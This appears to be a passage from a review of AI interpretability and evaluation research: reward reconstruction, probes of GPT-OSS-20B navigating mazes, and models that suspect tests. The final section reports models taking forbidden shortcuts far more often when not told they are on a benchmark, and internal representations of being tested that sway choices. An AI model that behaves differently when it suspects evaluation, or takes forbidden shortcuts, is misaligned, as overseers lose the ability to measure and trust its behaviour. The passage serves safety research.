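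A reconstructed reward can also help explain a known fault. One of the models had learned to write needlessly long responses. Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to divide the model's reconstructed reward into features and found 22 that were unusually active in examples of the fault. These fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. This step requires perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so it is less useful for finding a fault that nobody expects. The whole method also requires responses from the starting model, which a developer may not have released.

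### Looking inside a model that navigates a grid

It is hard to say which response in an ordinary conversation would best serve a given goal. Arghal and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving the language model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of mazes and telling it to reach a goal square in each, one move at a time. The goal came from these instructions rather than a training reward, so the study tests whether the model pursues the goal it has been given.

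The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore seemed to be responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the map.

Objects that merely looked like goals affected the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. It made few unnecessary moves in these mazes, but 75% of them were towards the key. Perhaps half of random moves would go towards the key, so the 75% is less striking than it sounds.

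In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71% of attempts, compared with 76% in the same maze without the key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agents that collected more keys than they could use had a similar preference for keys, but theirs came from training in which keys were scarce. An observer who saw GPT-OSS-20B only in mazes with locked doors couldn't have detected its preference, because fetching the key was part of the task.

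Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but often not in the exact cells.

This could help distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 58% would have been right on the map the probe reconstructed. But some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance, and overall the real map explained the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did (87% compared with 82%).

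Other probes predicted the model's upcoming moves. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time from the model's activity just before it began to reason, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 66% with activity from after the reasoning. Activity from before the reasoning predicted the next five moves in a row better, but the probe still got all five right only 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

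Finding a map or plan in a model's activity doesn't prove that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the activity with activity from a maze in which the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once. They regard the causal link between the internal map and the moves as an open question.

### Models that suspect a test

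*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated. This weakens inferences from such tests, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look the same as one that always behaves well.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives an example of how much this can matter. Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, took a forbidden or unintended shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice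 calls the results very tentative.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that in 43% of its test conversations with Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how those choices changed. Without that information, an investigator can't tell whether the model would have behaved better or worse outside the test.
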